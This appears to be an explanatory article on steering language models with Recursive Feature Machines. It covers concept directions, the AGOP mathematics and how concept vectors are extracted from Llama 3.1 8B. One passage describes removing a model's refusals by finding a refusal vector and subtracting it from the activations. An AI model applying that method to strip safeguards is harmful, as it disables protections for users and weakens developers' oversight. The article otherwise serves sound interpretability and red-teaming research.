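# Steering Language Models with Recursive Feature Machines

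## What is a concept direction in a language model, and what does steering do to it?

Steering changes what a language model writes by changing the numbers it computes while producing its answer. Someone picks a concept, such as a mood, a political leaning or the habit of refusing requests, finds a pattern of numbers inside the model that goes with it, and adds or subtracts that pattern while the model generates text. A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) is one algorithm for finding the pattern. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of MIT, Daniel Beaglehole and Mikhail Belkin of UC San Diego and their colleagues developed it as a general learning method and later applied it to language models. In one demonstration, described in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, they strengthened the concept "conspiracy theorist" in a model that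 handles images as well as text, then asked it for the origin of the "Blue Marble" photograph of the Earth. The model answered in a conspiracy theorist's tone.

The pattern is a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions.

### One prompt on its way through a model

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The main papers on RFM steering all use it. When a user gives it the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts that vocabulary at 128,000 tokens. If each word and the question mark make one token, the prompt has six. A chat model also receives a few formatting tokens around the prompt, which this example leaves out for now.

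An embedding layer replaces each token with a list of 4,096 numbers, and the lists then pass through 32 blocks. In each block, an attention part first mixes into each token's list a weighted combination of the lists for that token and the ones before it, so the numbers for "blue" come to depend on "sky". A small feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list they receive. A block's output for one token is called an activation, and the six-token prompt produces 192 of them (six at each of 32 blocks), or 786,432 numbers.

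After the last block, a readout layer turns the last token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The readout uses only the last token's activation, but attention carries information forward from all the earlier tokens. Steering depends on this, because it means a change to the numbers at "sky" in block 10 can alter every word that follows.

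### Directions and projections

An activation's 4,096 numbers can serve as coordinates, so the activation can be treated as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length 1, so directions differ only in where they point. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the products. The result measures how far the activation extends in that direction, and it can be negative.

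In a two-dimensional example, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 onto the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). Adding twice the first direction to the activation gives (4.2, 5.6). This raises the projection onto the first direction from 5 to 7 and leaves the projection onto the second at 0.

Steering replaces an activation *a*, a vector with 4,096 dimensions, with *a* + ε*c*. Here *c* is a concept vector, a direction of length 1 associated with the chosen concept, and ε is the control coefficient, which sets how strongly to steer. Because *c* has length 1, steering changes the activation's projection onto *c* by exactly ε, raising it if ε is positive and lowering it if ε is negative. The projection onto another direction *d* changes by ε times the dot product *d*·*c*, which is zero only if the two directions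 are perpendicular.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably handles far more concepts than that. Nearly perpendicular directions are common, though, since two drawn at random in this space typically overlap by about 1/64. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises, neural networks store many features in almost perpendicular directions and tolerate some interference between them. If so, pushing an activation along one concept's direction will usually shift others slightly too. This arithmetic also covers only the block where the push takes place. The blocks above it are nonlinear, and nobody can work out on paper what they will do with the altered activation.

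### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if a single fixed step led from male to female. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the activations of modern models and to concepts of every kind. A 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised the version in which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis, without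 testing it, to justify tools such as steering.

The survey separates a strong version of the claim, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week as a circle. Steering requires only the weak version, and only for the concept being steered. But the weak version is hard to refute, since failing to find a direction for one concept doesn't show that other concepts lack one. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the data.

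Kiho Park and colleagues' 2024 formulation is more useful for thinking about steering because it separates measurement from intervention. A concept may be linear in that a simple predictor can read it from the activations, or in that adding a vector to them changes the concept in the output. Park and colleagues showed that these two properties correspond under a suitable way of measuring angles, but their proof applies only to the last layer before the readout. People who steer with RFMs usually intervene at nearly every block, so they must rely on experiment rather than this proof.

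### How researchers look for a direction

Most searches for a concept direction start with a probe, a small predictor trained on activations to tell whether a concept is present. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, for example, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) find a direction for C++ code. They collect programming prompts, half asking for a solution in C++ and half in Python. They run each prompt through the model, record the last token's activation at every block, and train one probe per block to predict the label. The direction each probe relies on becomes the concept vector for its block.

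Whether a probe works can depend on how researchers define the concept. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes trained to tell black stones from white reached 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer.

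Difference in means, the simplest extraction method, needs no trained predictor. It subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it and uses the result as the direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, without using labels. For steering, researchers apply it to pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, in the hope that the concept accounts for most of the variation. Linear regression finds 4,096 weights, one per coordinate of the activation, that bring the weighted sum of the coordinates as close as possible to the label (1 for present, 0 for absent). Logistic regression also learns a weighted sum but converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Both regressions use the weights, rescaled to length 1, as the concept vector. An RFM trains a nonlinear predictor instead and uses the direction in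 which changing the activation most affects the prediction.

All of these methods return a direction for any set of labelled prompts, even if the labels are nonsense, so finding a direction is not evidence that the model represents the concept. One has to check whether the direction detects the concept in new text or changes the output in the intended way.

They also each start with a concept that somebody has named. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. Anthropic found its "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet this way in 2024, and strengthening the feature pulled the model's answers toward the bridge. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that such a search resembles "going fishing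 with a big net", whereas his group goes in "with bait for the right species of fish". The comparison is fair about the effort involved when the concept is known in advance, but it omits that sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

The obvious way to get a model to answer in a certain spirit is to ask for it in the prompt. This changes the model's input, and therefore its activations, but not the computation it performs. Methods for extracting concept vectors use this change in activations. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show training prompts that ask for thoughts on a statement such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.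 The resulting vector captures part of the instruction's effect on the activations, and one can then add it while the model answers a prompt that never mentions marriage.

Prompting and steering differ most clearly when a model refuses a request. To get past a refusal by prompting, a tester has to search for odd phrasings that happen to work on particular questions. With steering, which Davarmanesh and colleagues describe as far more direct, the tester finds the vector for refusal and subtracts it from the model's activations. This comparison doesn't settle whether steering also beats a well-written prompt on ordinary tasks.

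Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its parameters or adds new ones. LoRA, a popular method, freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices alongside them. ReFT, a related method, trains small matrices that modify activations. This is close to steering, except that ReFT learns the direction from finished answers instead of from a probe. Hsu and colleagues point out that this training data takes more work to produce, because fine-tuning needs a whole written answer for each prompt, while a probe needs only one label. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged, so setting the control coefficient to zero restores the original model.

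### Where the method came from

Researchers were adding vectors to activations before anyone used an RFM to find them. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) searched, for each target sentence, for a vector that would make a frozen GPT-2 produce it. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues used added vectors to turn negative sentiment positive and to make output less toxic, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the wider programme of reading and controlling concepts in a model's activations. The RFM grew out of separate research on how neural networks learn which features of their input matter. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposed that networks progressively reweight features according to their influence on the predictions. *Science* published the developed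 account in 2024 as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*. In February 2025 Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied the algorithm to the activations of Llama and Gemma models. They revised the preprint that May, and it appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. In follow-up work, Davarmanesh and colleagues changed which tokens and blocks the method uses, and Hsu and colleagues made the strength of steering depend on the text. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, includes the RFM among its methods for computing directions.

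### Who can steer a model

Steering requires access to a model's activations, both to read them when finding the vectors and to overwrite them during generation. Users of an open model such as Llama run the computation themselves, so they can do this with a few lines of code. A chat window or an ordinary paid interface that accepts and returns text doesn't give this access. The 2026 *Science* study therefore used open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, and UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* notes that the researchers could not test closed commercial models such as Claude. Companies that build closed models can steer their own, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge.

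## How does a Recursive Feature Machine find the directions that matter?

Like any other probe, an RFM starts from labelled activations at one block. It fits a predictor to the labels, measures which directions of change in an activation would most alter the prediction, and refits the predictor with more weight on those directions. After a few rounds, the direction with the most weight serves as the concept vector for that block. The algorithm works on any numerical data, and much of the evidence about it comes from images, tables and toy problems.

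### Predicting a label from similar activations

The predictor is a kernel machine, which predicts the label of a new point from its similarity to the training points. A kernel is the function that computes the similarity. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole and colleagues use the Laplace kernel with a feature matrix M:

K_M(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

x and z are two activations, ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and L is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. For Llama 3.1 8B, M is a 4,096-by-4,096 table. It starts as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes the square root the ordinary distance between x and z. With L = 1, a point has similarity 1 to itself, about 0.37 to a point at distance 1 and about 0.14 to a point at distance 2. Changing M changes how distance is measured. If M has a large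 entry for one coordinate and tiny entries for the rest, two activations are dissimilar only when they differ in that coordinate.

For n training activations x₁ to xₙ, the predictor is a weighted sum of similarities:

f(x) = α₁K_M(x, x₁) + … + αₙK_M(x, xₙ)

Kernel ridge regression finds the n weights α by solving the n linear equations (K + λI)α = y, where K holds the similarities between all pairs of training points, I is the identity matrix and y lists the labels. With λ = 0, the predictor would reproduce every training label exactly, including any that are wrong. A positive λ, the ridge penalty, makes the weights smaller and the predictor smoother, but the predictor fits the training labels less closely. *Aggregate and conquer* uses the name "kernel ridge regression" but omits λ from its formula. The RFM pseudocode in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues,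 2025) includes it.

The resulting f is nonlinear. It can fall and then rise along a straight line through activation space, which no weighted sum of the coordinates can do.

### From slopes to a matrix

The next step is to measure how f responds to small changes in an activation x. The gradient ∇f(x) contains 4,096 slopes, one per coordinate. Each slope measures how fast the prediction changes as its coordinate increases and the others stay fixed. These slopes are taken with respect to the predictor's input, whereas training a neural network uses slopes with respect to its parameters.

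For the Laplace kernel, the gradient at x is a weighted sum of the vectors M(x − xᵢ), one for each training point xᵢ. In the first round M is the identity, so the gradient at a training point is a weighted sum of differences between training activations. The gradients in later rounds stay in the space spanned by those differences, which has at most 199 dimensions out of 4,096 when there are 200 prompts. An RFM therefore can't return a direction along which its training activations didn't vary.

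The Average Gradient Outer Product (AGOP) collects the gradients from all the training points into one matrix:

AGOP = (1/n) [∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ]

Each term is a 4,096 by 4,096 table whose entry in row j and column k is slope j multiplied by slope k. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) explains that, for any direction v of length 1, vᵀ(AGOP)v is the average squared slope of f along v. This average is largest along the top eigenvector of the AGOP, where it equals the corresponding eigenvalue. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor.) Because the slopes are squared, a prediction that rises along v at some points and falls at others still counts as sensitive to v.

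Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, liken the procedure to a supervised PCA. It looks for variation in the prediction instead of in the activations. Statisticians used gradients this way long before. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* lists several forerunners, one of which already alternated between estimating a function and estimating its gradient.

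### Why the steps repeat

The AGOP now replaces M in the kernel, and the algorithm runs the ridge regression again. In the first fit, the concept can have very little effect on the distance between activations. Suppose two activations differ by 1 along the concept's direction and by 10 along everything else combined. The distance between them is √101, or about 10.05, and it would be 10 if they didn't differ in the concept at all. Once M gives the concept's direction more weight, activations that share the concept move closer together in the kernel's distance, the regression can separate the labels more easily, and its gradients point more consistently along the concept's direction.

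This works only if the first fit, though poor, already responds more to the directions that matter. A 2023 result by Yuan and colleagues, cited in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024), gives some reason to expect this. They found that, with surprisingly few samples, the AGOP of a learned predictor resembles that of the target function. According to Beaglehole and colleagues, users typically run at most ten rounds and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. Some versions use the square root of the AGOP, which makes the reweighting gentler.

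When the predictor is a weighted sum, the sharpening is simple enough to compute by hand. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) analyses this case. Suppose there is a single training example with inputs (2, 1) and label 2, so the weights must satisfy 2b₁ + b₂ = 2. Of the infinitely many pairs that do, the one with the smallest b₁² + b₂² is (0.8, 0.4). The slopes of a weighted sum are its weights, so the diagonal of the AGOP is (0.64, 0.16). If the second round uses this diagonal as M, it minimises b₁²/0.64 + b₂²/0.16 and gives (0.94, 0.12). The third round gives (0.996, 0.008), so the prediction now depends almost entirely on the first input.

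That example didn't show that the second input was irrelevant. The rounds exaggerate whatever differences between directions the first fit happens to produce, which helps if only a few directions matter but is misleading if many do.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that linear RFMs are a rewritten form of iteratively reweighted least squares, an established method for finding solutions that use few inputs. That method's convergence guarantees carry over to linear RFMs for a range of powers of the AGOP, and higher powers favour few directions more strongly. In tests on filling in missing entries of a matrix whose rows are combinations of a few patterns, the version that corresponds to M = AGOP needed up to thousands fewer known entries than three-layer linear neural networks. But on regression problems with 5 to 15 relevant inputs among 1,000 or 2,000, a version that favours few directions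 less strongly did better, so a stronger preference isn't always an improvement. The proofs cover linear predictors, not the Laplace kernel that people use on activations.

### Six points in a plane

The AGOP can find directions that simpler methods miss, as a small example shows. The example takes the predictor as given, so it illustrates only one step of an RFM. The four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have the label 1/2, and the two points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the label 0. The predictor f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 reproduces all six labels, and its gradient is (x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂).

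| Points | Label | Gradient | Gradient times its transpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1/2 | (1, 1) | all ones |
| (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | 1/2 | (−1, −1) | all ones |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | all zeros |

Four of the six products are the all-ones matrix and two are zero, so their average, the AGOP, is 2/3 times the all-ones matrix. Multiplying the AGOP by (1, 1)/√2 gives 4/3 times the same vector, so this vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4/3. The perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 0, so (1, 1)/√2 is the top eigenvector. This is the correct direction because the label depends only on x₁ + x₂.

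Difference in means finds no direction here, because the four points with label 1/2 and the two with label 0 both average to (0, 0). With equal means, neither coordinate has a linear relation to the label, so linear regression gives both a weight of zero. The points have variance 1 along (1, −1)/√2 and only 1/3 along (1, 1)/√2, so PCA picks the first direction, which has no effect on the label.

Using this AGOP as M in the next round's kernel would make distances match the labels better. By ordinary distance, (1, 0) is 1 away from (1, −1), which has a different label, and 1.41 away from (0, 1), which has the same label. With the AGOP as M, these distances become 0.82 and 0, because points with the same x₁ + x₂ coincide. Coinciding points also have identical rows in K, so a positive λ in the ridge term is needed to give the equations for α a unique solution, as well as for smoothness.

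Complete runs have found such directions in larger versions of the problem. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained RFMs on sparse parities, where each example has 50 inputs, each positive or negative, and the label depends on the sign of the product of a few of them. No single input predicts the label on its own. After five rounds, the feature matrix had picked out the relevant inputs. The training sets had 500 examples when two inputs mattered, 5,000 for three and 50,000 for four. By comparison, Hsu and colleagues fit their RFM probes to between 50 and 200 prompts, whose activations have thousands of dimensions. Activations are far more structured than random signs, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest that a few hundred prompts may be too few to reveal a concept with no linear trace. It takes experiments to find out how often the nonlinear fit improves steering.

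### A direction without a sign

The six-point example also shows a problem for steering. Starting from the origin, where f is 0, a step of length 1 along (1, 1)/√2 in either direction raises the prediction to 1. So adding the vector and subtracting it both strengthen the "concept" there, and no fixed push weakens it everywhere. Lowering the prediction requires moving each point toward the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which means pushing points on opposite sides of the line in opposite directions.

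The AGOP always discards the sign of the gradient, because g and −g have the same outer product, and if v is an eigenvector then so is −v. When the prediction rises steadily along v, the labels can restore the sign, because activations with the concept will lie further toward one end of v. In the six-point example they can't, because the projections onto v are uncorrelated with the labels. An RFM may therefore detect a concept well and still return a vector for which neither direction corresponds to more of the concept.

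### Do neural networks learn features in the same way?

The first layer of a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. The matrix WᵀW records how strongly the layer stretches each direction of the input, so it plays the same role as M in the kernel. The 2024 *Science* paper put forward the neural feature ansatz, which states that training makes WᵀW proportional to the network's own AGOP. (An ansatz is an educated guess to be tested.) The claim also covers deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's own input. The 2022 preprint stated plain proportionality, while later papers such as *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) raise the AGOP to a power, usually 1/2. If the ansatz is right, an RFM explicitly computes the AGOP that a network learns implicitly during training.

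The preprint tests this on 121 tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. The median correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was above 0.85. For networks that classify photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was 0.970 for neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks and 0.998 for smiling. The researchers started the first layer near zero and, in the tabular tests, subtracted the initial weights before comparing, and both choices favour agreement.

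High correlations can also occur without training. Any input reaches the rest of the network through W, so every gradient has the form Wᵀ times something, and the AGOP has the form Wᵀ(…)W. If the middle factor is close to the identity matrix, the AGOP will resemble WᵀW whether or not the network has learned anything. In one five-layer linear network, Tansley and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.915 before training and 1.000 after it. One of the theorems in the preprint derives the match for networks with an arbitrary first layer and random, infinitely wide later layers, so it doesn't show that training produced the match.

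RFMs provide better evidence because they contain no W that could create the resemblance. Across 12 face-classification tasks, the top eigenvector of the RFM's feature matrix correlated above 0.99 with that of the trained network's first layer. The two also make the same mistakes. One experiment used 500 pictures of airplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small added star whose colour identified the class. A neural network fitted the training pictures almost perfectly while scoring about 80% on new ones, then rose to 99.38% as its first layer came to rely on the star. An RFM also came to rely on the star, and its accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% over its rounds.

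Accuracy rose only because the test pictures had the same star, so the learned feature would be useless on photographs without it. The AGOP can expose such shortcuts. In the preprint's example, a network recognised lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. In steering, if the prompts with a concept share some accidental feature, an RFM will probably amplify that feature too, but researchers can inspect its eigenvectors for signs of the problem.

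### Where the ansatz holds and where it fails

Later theory has confirmed the ansatz in simple networks and found limits to it in others. For networks with no nonlinear steps, Tansley and colleagues prove that the first layer's WᵀW equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/k, where k is the number of layers. The proof requires either suitably matched initial weights or weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training and gradually brings about the match. The exponent 1/2 is therefore correct only when these networks have two layers.

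They also give a small nonlinear network for which no positive exponent makes the ansatz hold. It computes the positive part of x₁ plus the positive part of x₂. Its weight matrix is the identity, so WᵀW is also the identity, with zeros off the diagonal. But when both inputs are positive, the output has slope 1 in each, so the AGOP has nonzero entries off the diagonal, and no positive power of it is proportional to the identity. Adding a third hidden unit can make the ansatz hold exactly, even if that unit has no influence on the output.

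Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain why the ansatz usually holds approximately. Once training with weight decay has settled, the data's pull on each weight exactly balances the decay's. Rearranging that balance gives an exact formula for WᵀW. The formula multiplies each layer input by the slope of the training error with respect to that input, then averages over the data. For a common family of kernels, this formula and the AGOP have the same structure and differ only in how they weight pairs of data points. In a test on arithmetic modulo 61 (where sums wrap around like hours on a clock), the weights they gave to these pairs were nearly proportional.

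The same team built a case where the AGOP and WᵀW differ sharply. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 training points are (1, 1, 0, 0). Only the first two inputs have any slope at that point, so they dominate the AGOP. The network must still fit the rare points, so its weights mostly reflect the large x₃x₄ term. After a million training steps, the AGOP's similarity to WᵀW was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the exact formula. The dataset is contrived, but it shows that an AGOP describes how a predictor behaves at the points in the average, so a concept vector depends on which prompts someone chose.

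Another construction by Tansley and colleagues, the function cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂, matters more for steering. With n = 10, changing the first input can never move the output by more than 0.2, because the cosine term stays between −0.1 and 0.1. But that term oscillates so fast that its average squared slope is about 50, against 1 for the second input, so the AGOP's top eigenvector would point along the first input. Steering moves an activation a finite distance, and a direction with steep local slopes may achieve little over that distance. The ridge penalty discourages such oscillations in a fitted predictor, but only a steering test shows whether a direction's effect persists over the distance steered.

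These counterexamples don't make the RFM a worse learning algorithm, because it fits its own predictor to labelled activations. The quality of the vectors it finds doesn't depend on how the language model learned its features. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP in the RFM with their exact formula and got almost the same average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets, 85.22% against 85.10%. The plain Laplace kernel, which does no feature learning, reached 83.71%. The gain seems to come from reweighting the inputs by their influence, and the AGOP is one of several ways to measure that influence.

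### The record on tables of data

The RFM has its longest record in tabular prediction. The preprint compares it with earlier results for 179 methods on 121 classification datasets. The RFM averaged 85.37% accuracy, while random forests, the best of the 179, averaged 81.96%. The Laplace kernel alone averaged 83.76%, so slightly less than half of the RFM's lead over random forests came from feature learning and the rest from the choice of kernel. The RFM took 40 minutes to run on all the datasets, compared with 5 hours for neural networks on the same machine.

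A plain RFM learns one M for the whole dataset, which is a problem when different inputs matter in different regions. Beaglehole and colleagues give the example of a function that depends on three inputs when a seventh is positive and on three others when it is negative. A plain RFM marks all seven as relevant but doesn't show which belong together. Their xRFM first splits the data along the AGOP's top eigenvector, keeps splitting until each part is small enough, and fits a separate RFM to each part. On the TALENT benchmark, it had the lowest error of 32 methods across 100 regression datasets and ranked third on 200 classification datasets, ahead of the boosted decision trees that most practitioners use for such data.

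These are strong results on public benchmarks, but people who helped develop the RFM ran all of the comparisons. The tables in these benchmarks also typically have many more rows than columns, while a probe for steering has perhaps 200 rows and 4,096 columns, so a good score on the benchmarks doesn't guarantee a good score on activations.

### What it costs on activations

Fitting takes little compute because there are few examples. K has one row and one column per example, and the work of solving the equations grows faster than the square of the number of examples. This is why xRFM usually splits large datasets into parts of at most 60,000 examples. A concept needs far fewer, and Beaglehole and colleagues use as few as 64 labelled prompts. With 200 prompts, K has 40,000 entries and the ridge regression requires solving 200 equations in 200 unknowns.

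For activations with 4,096 numbers, M has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, which take up 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Each of Llama's 32 blocks needs its own M, so keeping them all would take about 2.1 gigabytes. Steering uses only a vector of 4,096 numbers from each block, so the matrices don't need to be kept. A program can even avoid building M in full. An AGOP from 200 prompts is an average of 200 outer products, so it has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues and can be computed from the 200 gradients, which hold 819,200 numbers in total.

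## How is a concept vector extracted from a model and added back while it writes?

Fear of marriage is a convenient example because it is harmless and easy to recognise in an answer. It is one of the 512 concepts steered in the 2026 *Science* study, and Davarmanesh and colleagues show the kind of prompts used to extract its vectors from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Four hundred prompts

The researchers start with 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness" and "Truth is objective". They turn each one into a prompt by putting the question "What are your thoughts on the following statement?" before it. Then they add the prefix "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." to 200 of the prompts and leave the other 200 unchanged. The statements don't have to concern marriage because the prefix supplies the concept.

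Beaglehole and colleagues run all 400 prompts through the model and, at each block, record the activation of one token near the end of the prompt. Llama's chat format closes every prompt with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header and a line break. These tokens come after the prefix and the statement, so attention can carry information from both into them. Because the recorded token is the same in every prompt, differences between its activations must come from the text before it or from its position. The researchers use the marker that closes the header, and this choice matters a great deal.

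This produces 12,800 activations (400 at each of 32 blocks), or about 52 million numbers. An activation gets the label 1 if its prompt had the prefix and 0 if it didn't. One prefixed prompt may shift the model's activations strongly and another hardly at all, but both get the label 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues later tried to fix this weakness with graded labels.

The two halves also differ in ways other than fear of marriage. Only the prefixed prompts contain an instruction to play a role, and they are several tokens longer, which changes the position of the recorded token. Because these differences always occur together, a probe can't separate them. A direction for "playing a role" would predict the labels as well as a direction for fear of marriage. Giving the second half a different role, such as someone who loves weddings, would remove that ambiguity, but the vector would then contrast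 two attitudes to marriage.

### One vector for each block

At each block, the researchers fit a separate RFM to the 400 activations and their labels. In the February 2025 preprint, Beaglehole and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training examples, which would be 80 of the 400, and use them to choose among six bandwidths from 0.2 to 1,000 and five ridge penalties from 0.001 to 10. Each RFM runs for eight rounds. The researchers leave out the constant term that many regressions add to the prediction, because they found that directions extracted with it steered worse.

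The top eigenvector of the final AGOP, scaled to length 1, becomes the block's concept vector. Steering doesn't use the other eigenvectors. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, so it has 32 vectors for fear of marriage.

An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the researchers still have to determine which direction corresponds to more fear. They project all the training activations onto the vector and compute the correlation between the projections and the labels. If the correlation is negative, they multiply the vector by −1.

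Suppose two prefixed prompts have projections of −3 and −2, and two plain prompts have projections of 1 and 0. The correlation between these projections and the labels 1, 1, 0, 0 is about −0.95. Flipping the vector changes the projections to 3, 2, −1 and 0, so the prefixed prompts now have the larger projections.

With labels of 1 and 0, this rule amounts to comparing two averages and pointing the vector toward the half with the prefix. The RFM finds the line by fitting a nonlinear predictor, but the sign comes from the same information that difference in means uses. If the two averages nearly coincide along the line, the sign is close to random. The researchers apply the rule separately at every block, since a vector with the wrong sign at one block would counteract the vectors at neighbouring blocks.

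### Other kinds of training text

The February 2025 preprint also makes prompts with and without a concept from existing text, instead of adding a prefix. To separate the physicist Isaac Newton from the American football player Cam Newton, Beaglehole and colleagues took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and preceded each with the same question: "Is the following fact about Isaac Newton?" A sentence about the laws of motion got the label 1, and one about rookie passing records got 0. The instruction stays fixed and the content varies, the reverse of the marriage prompts. For political leaning, they used sentences from the articles on the positions of the Republican and Democratic parties and asked which party supports each position.

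The Newton prompts may also allow a shortcut. The right answer to the question is "yes" for every sentence labelled 1 and "no" for every other sentence, so a direction that represents only "yes" would fit the labels perfectly. The vectors seem to contain more than that, because when the researchers added the Isaac vectors and asked about Cam Newton's accomplishments, Llama described him as an English mathematician who wrote the *Principia*.

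For languages, the training prompts contained half-finished translations. To steer from Python to JavaScript, the researchers gave the model a Python program with an instruction to complete its translation, followed by the first half of a version in JavaScript (label 1) or Python (label 0). Each prompt ended partway through a program in one of the two languages, so the last token's activation presumably reflects which language the model is about to write. The researchers built the prompts for human languages, poetry and Shakespearean English the same way. For hallucination, the prompts combined a partial answer with an instruction to complete it either with correct information or with something made up that seems correct.

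Labels can also be numbers on a scale. Beaglehole and colleagues put Amazon reviews of household appliances into prompts requesting a rating out of 5 and used the customer's rating, from 1 to 5, as the label. Kernel ridge regression fits these numbers just as it fits 1 and 0, and the rest of the procedure doesn't change. When they added the resulting vectors while Llama or Gemma reviewed 100 "average" items, changing the coefficient moved the ratings gradually between the extremes. Linear regression could use the same labels. Difference in means, PCA and ordinary logistic regression need two classes, so they would have to put a four-star review either in the same class as a five-star one or in the opposite class.

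### Why the prompts don't need partners

PCA does need paired prompts. Researchers subtract the activations in each pair, flip the sign of about half the differences at random, and run PCA on the result. PCA measures variation around an average, so without the flips, whatever all the differences had in common would become part of that average and be lost. The method works best when the prompts in each pair differ only in the concept, because the subtraction then cancels everything else.

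An RFM takes a list of individually labeled activations, and neither the regression nor the AGOP needs the examples to be paired. This is an advantage over PCA, but not over simpler methods such as linear regression, logistic regression and difference in means, which don't need pairs either. It matters most for text that somebody else wrote. For example, a Wikipedia sentence about the *Principia* has no counterpart in a football player's biography. Without pairing, the two classes can also differ in size. When Beaglehole and colleagues ran the PCA-based method of Zou and colleagues on unbalanced detection data, they had to repeat examples from the smaller class until both classes were the same size.

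Pairs are still useful because they hold the subject matter constant. In the marriage data, 200 statements have the prefix and a different 200 do not, so chance differences in topic between the halves can affect the vector. A larger sample should reduce these differences. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested 1,200 prompts instead of 400 on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. With labels of 1 and 0, the average steering score rose from 83.0% to 83.4% in Llama 3.1 and fell from 74.7% to 72.1% in Llama 3.3, so chance differences between the halves are probably not what limits the method.

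### What extraction costs

UC San Diego reports that finding a concept's patterns and steering with them took less than one minute on a single Nvidia A100 chip, with fewer than 500 training samples. That fits the 400 prompts above and the MIT News description of 100 prompts related to a concept and 100 unrelated ones.

The time is plausible too. Trying 30 combinations of bandwidth and ridge penalty for eight rounds at each of 32 blocks takes 7,680 regressions, each on only 320 training examples. Even if the program builds every feature matrix in full, that comes to roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which an A100 at full speed would finish in about ten seconds. Real programs run slower than that. Processing 400 short prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model adds only a few seconds.

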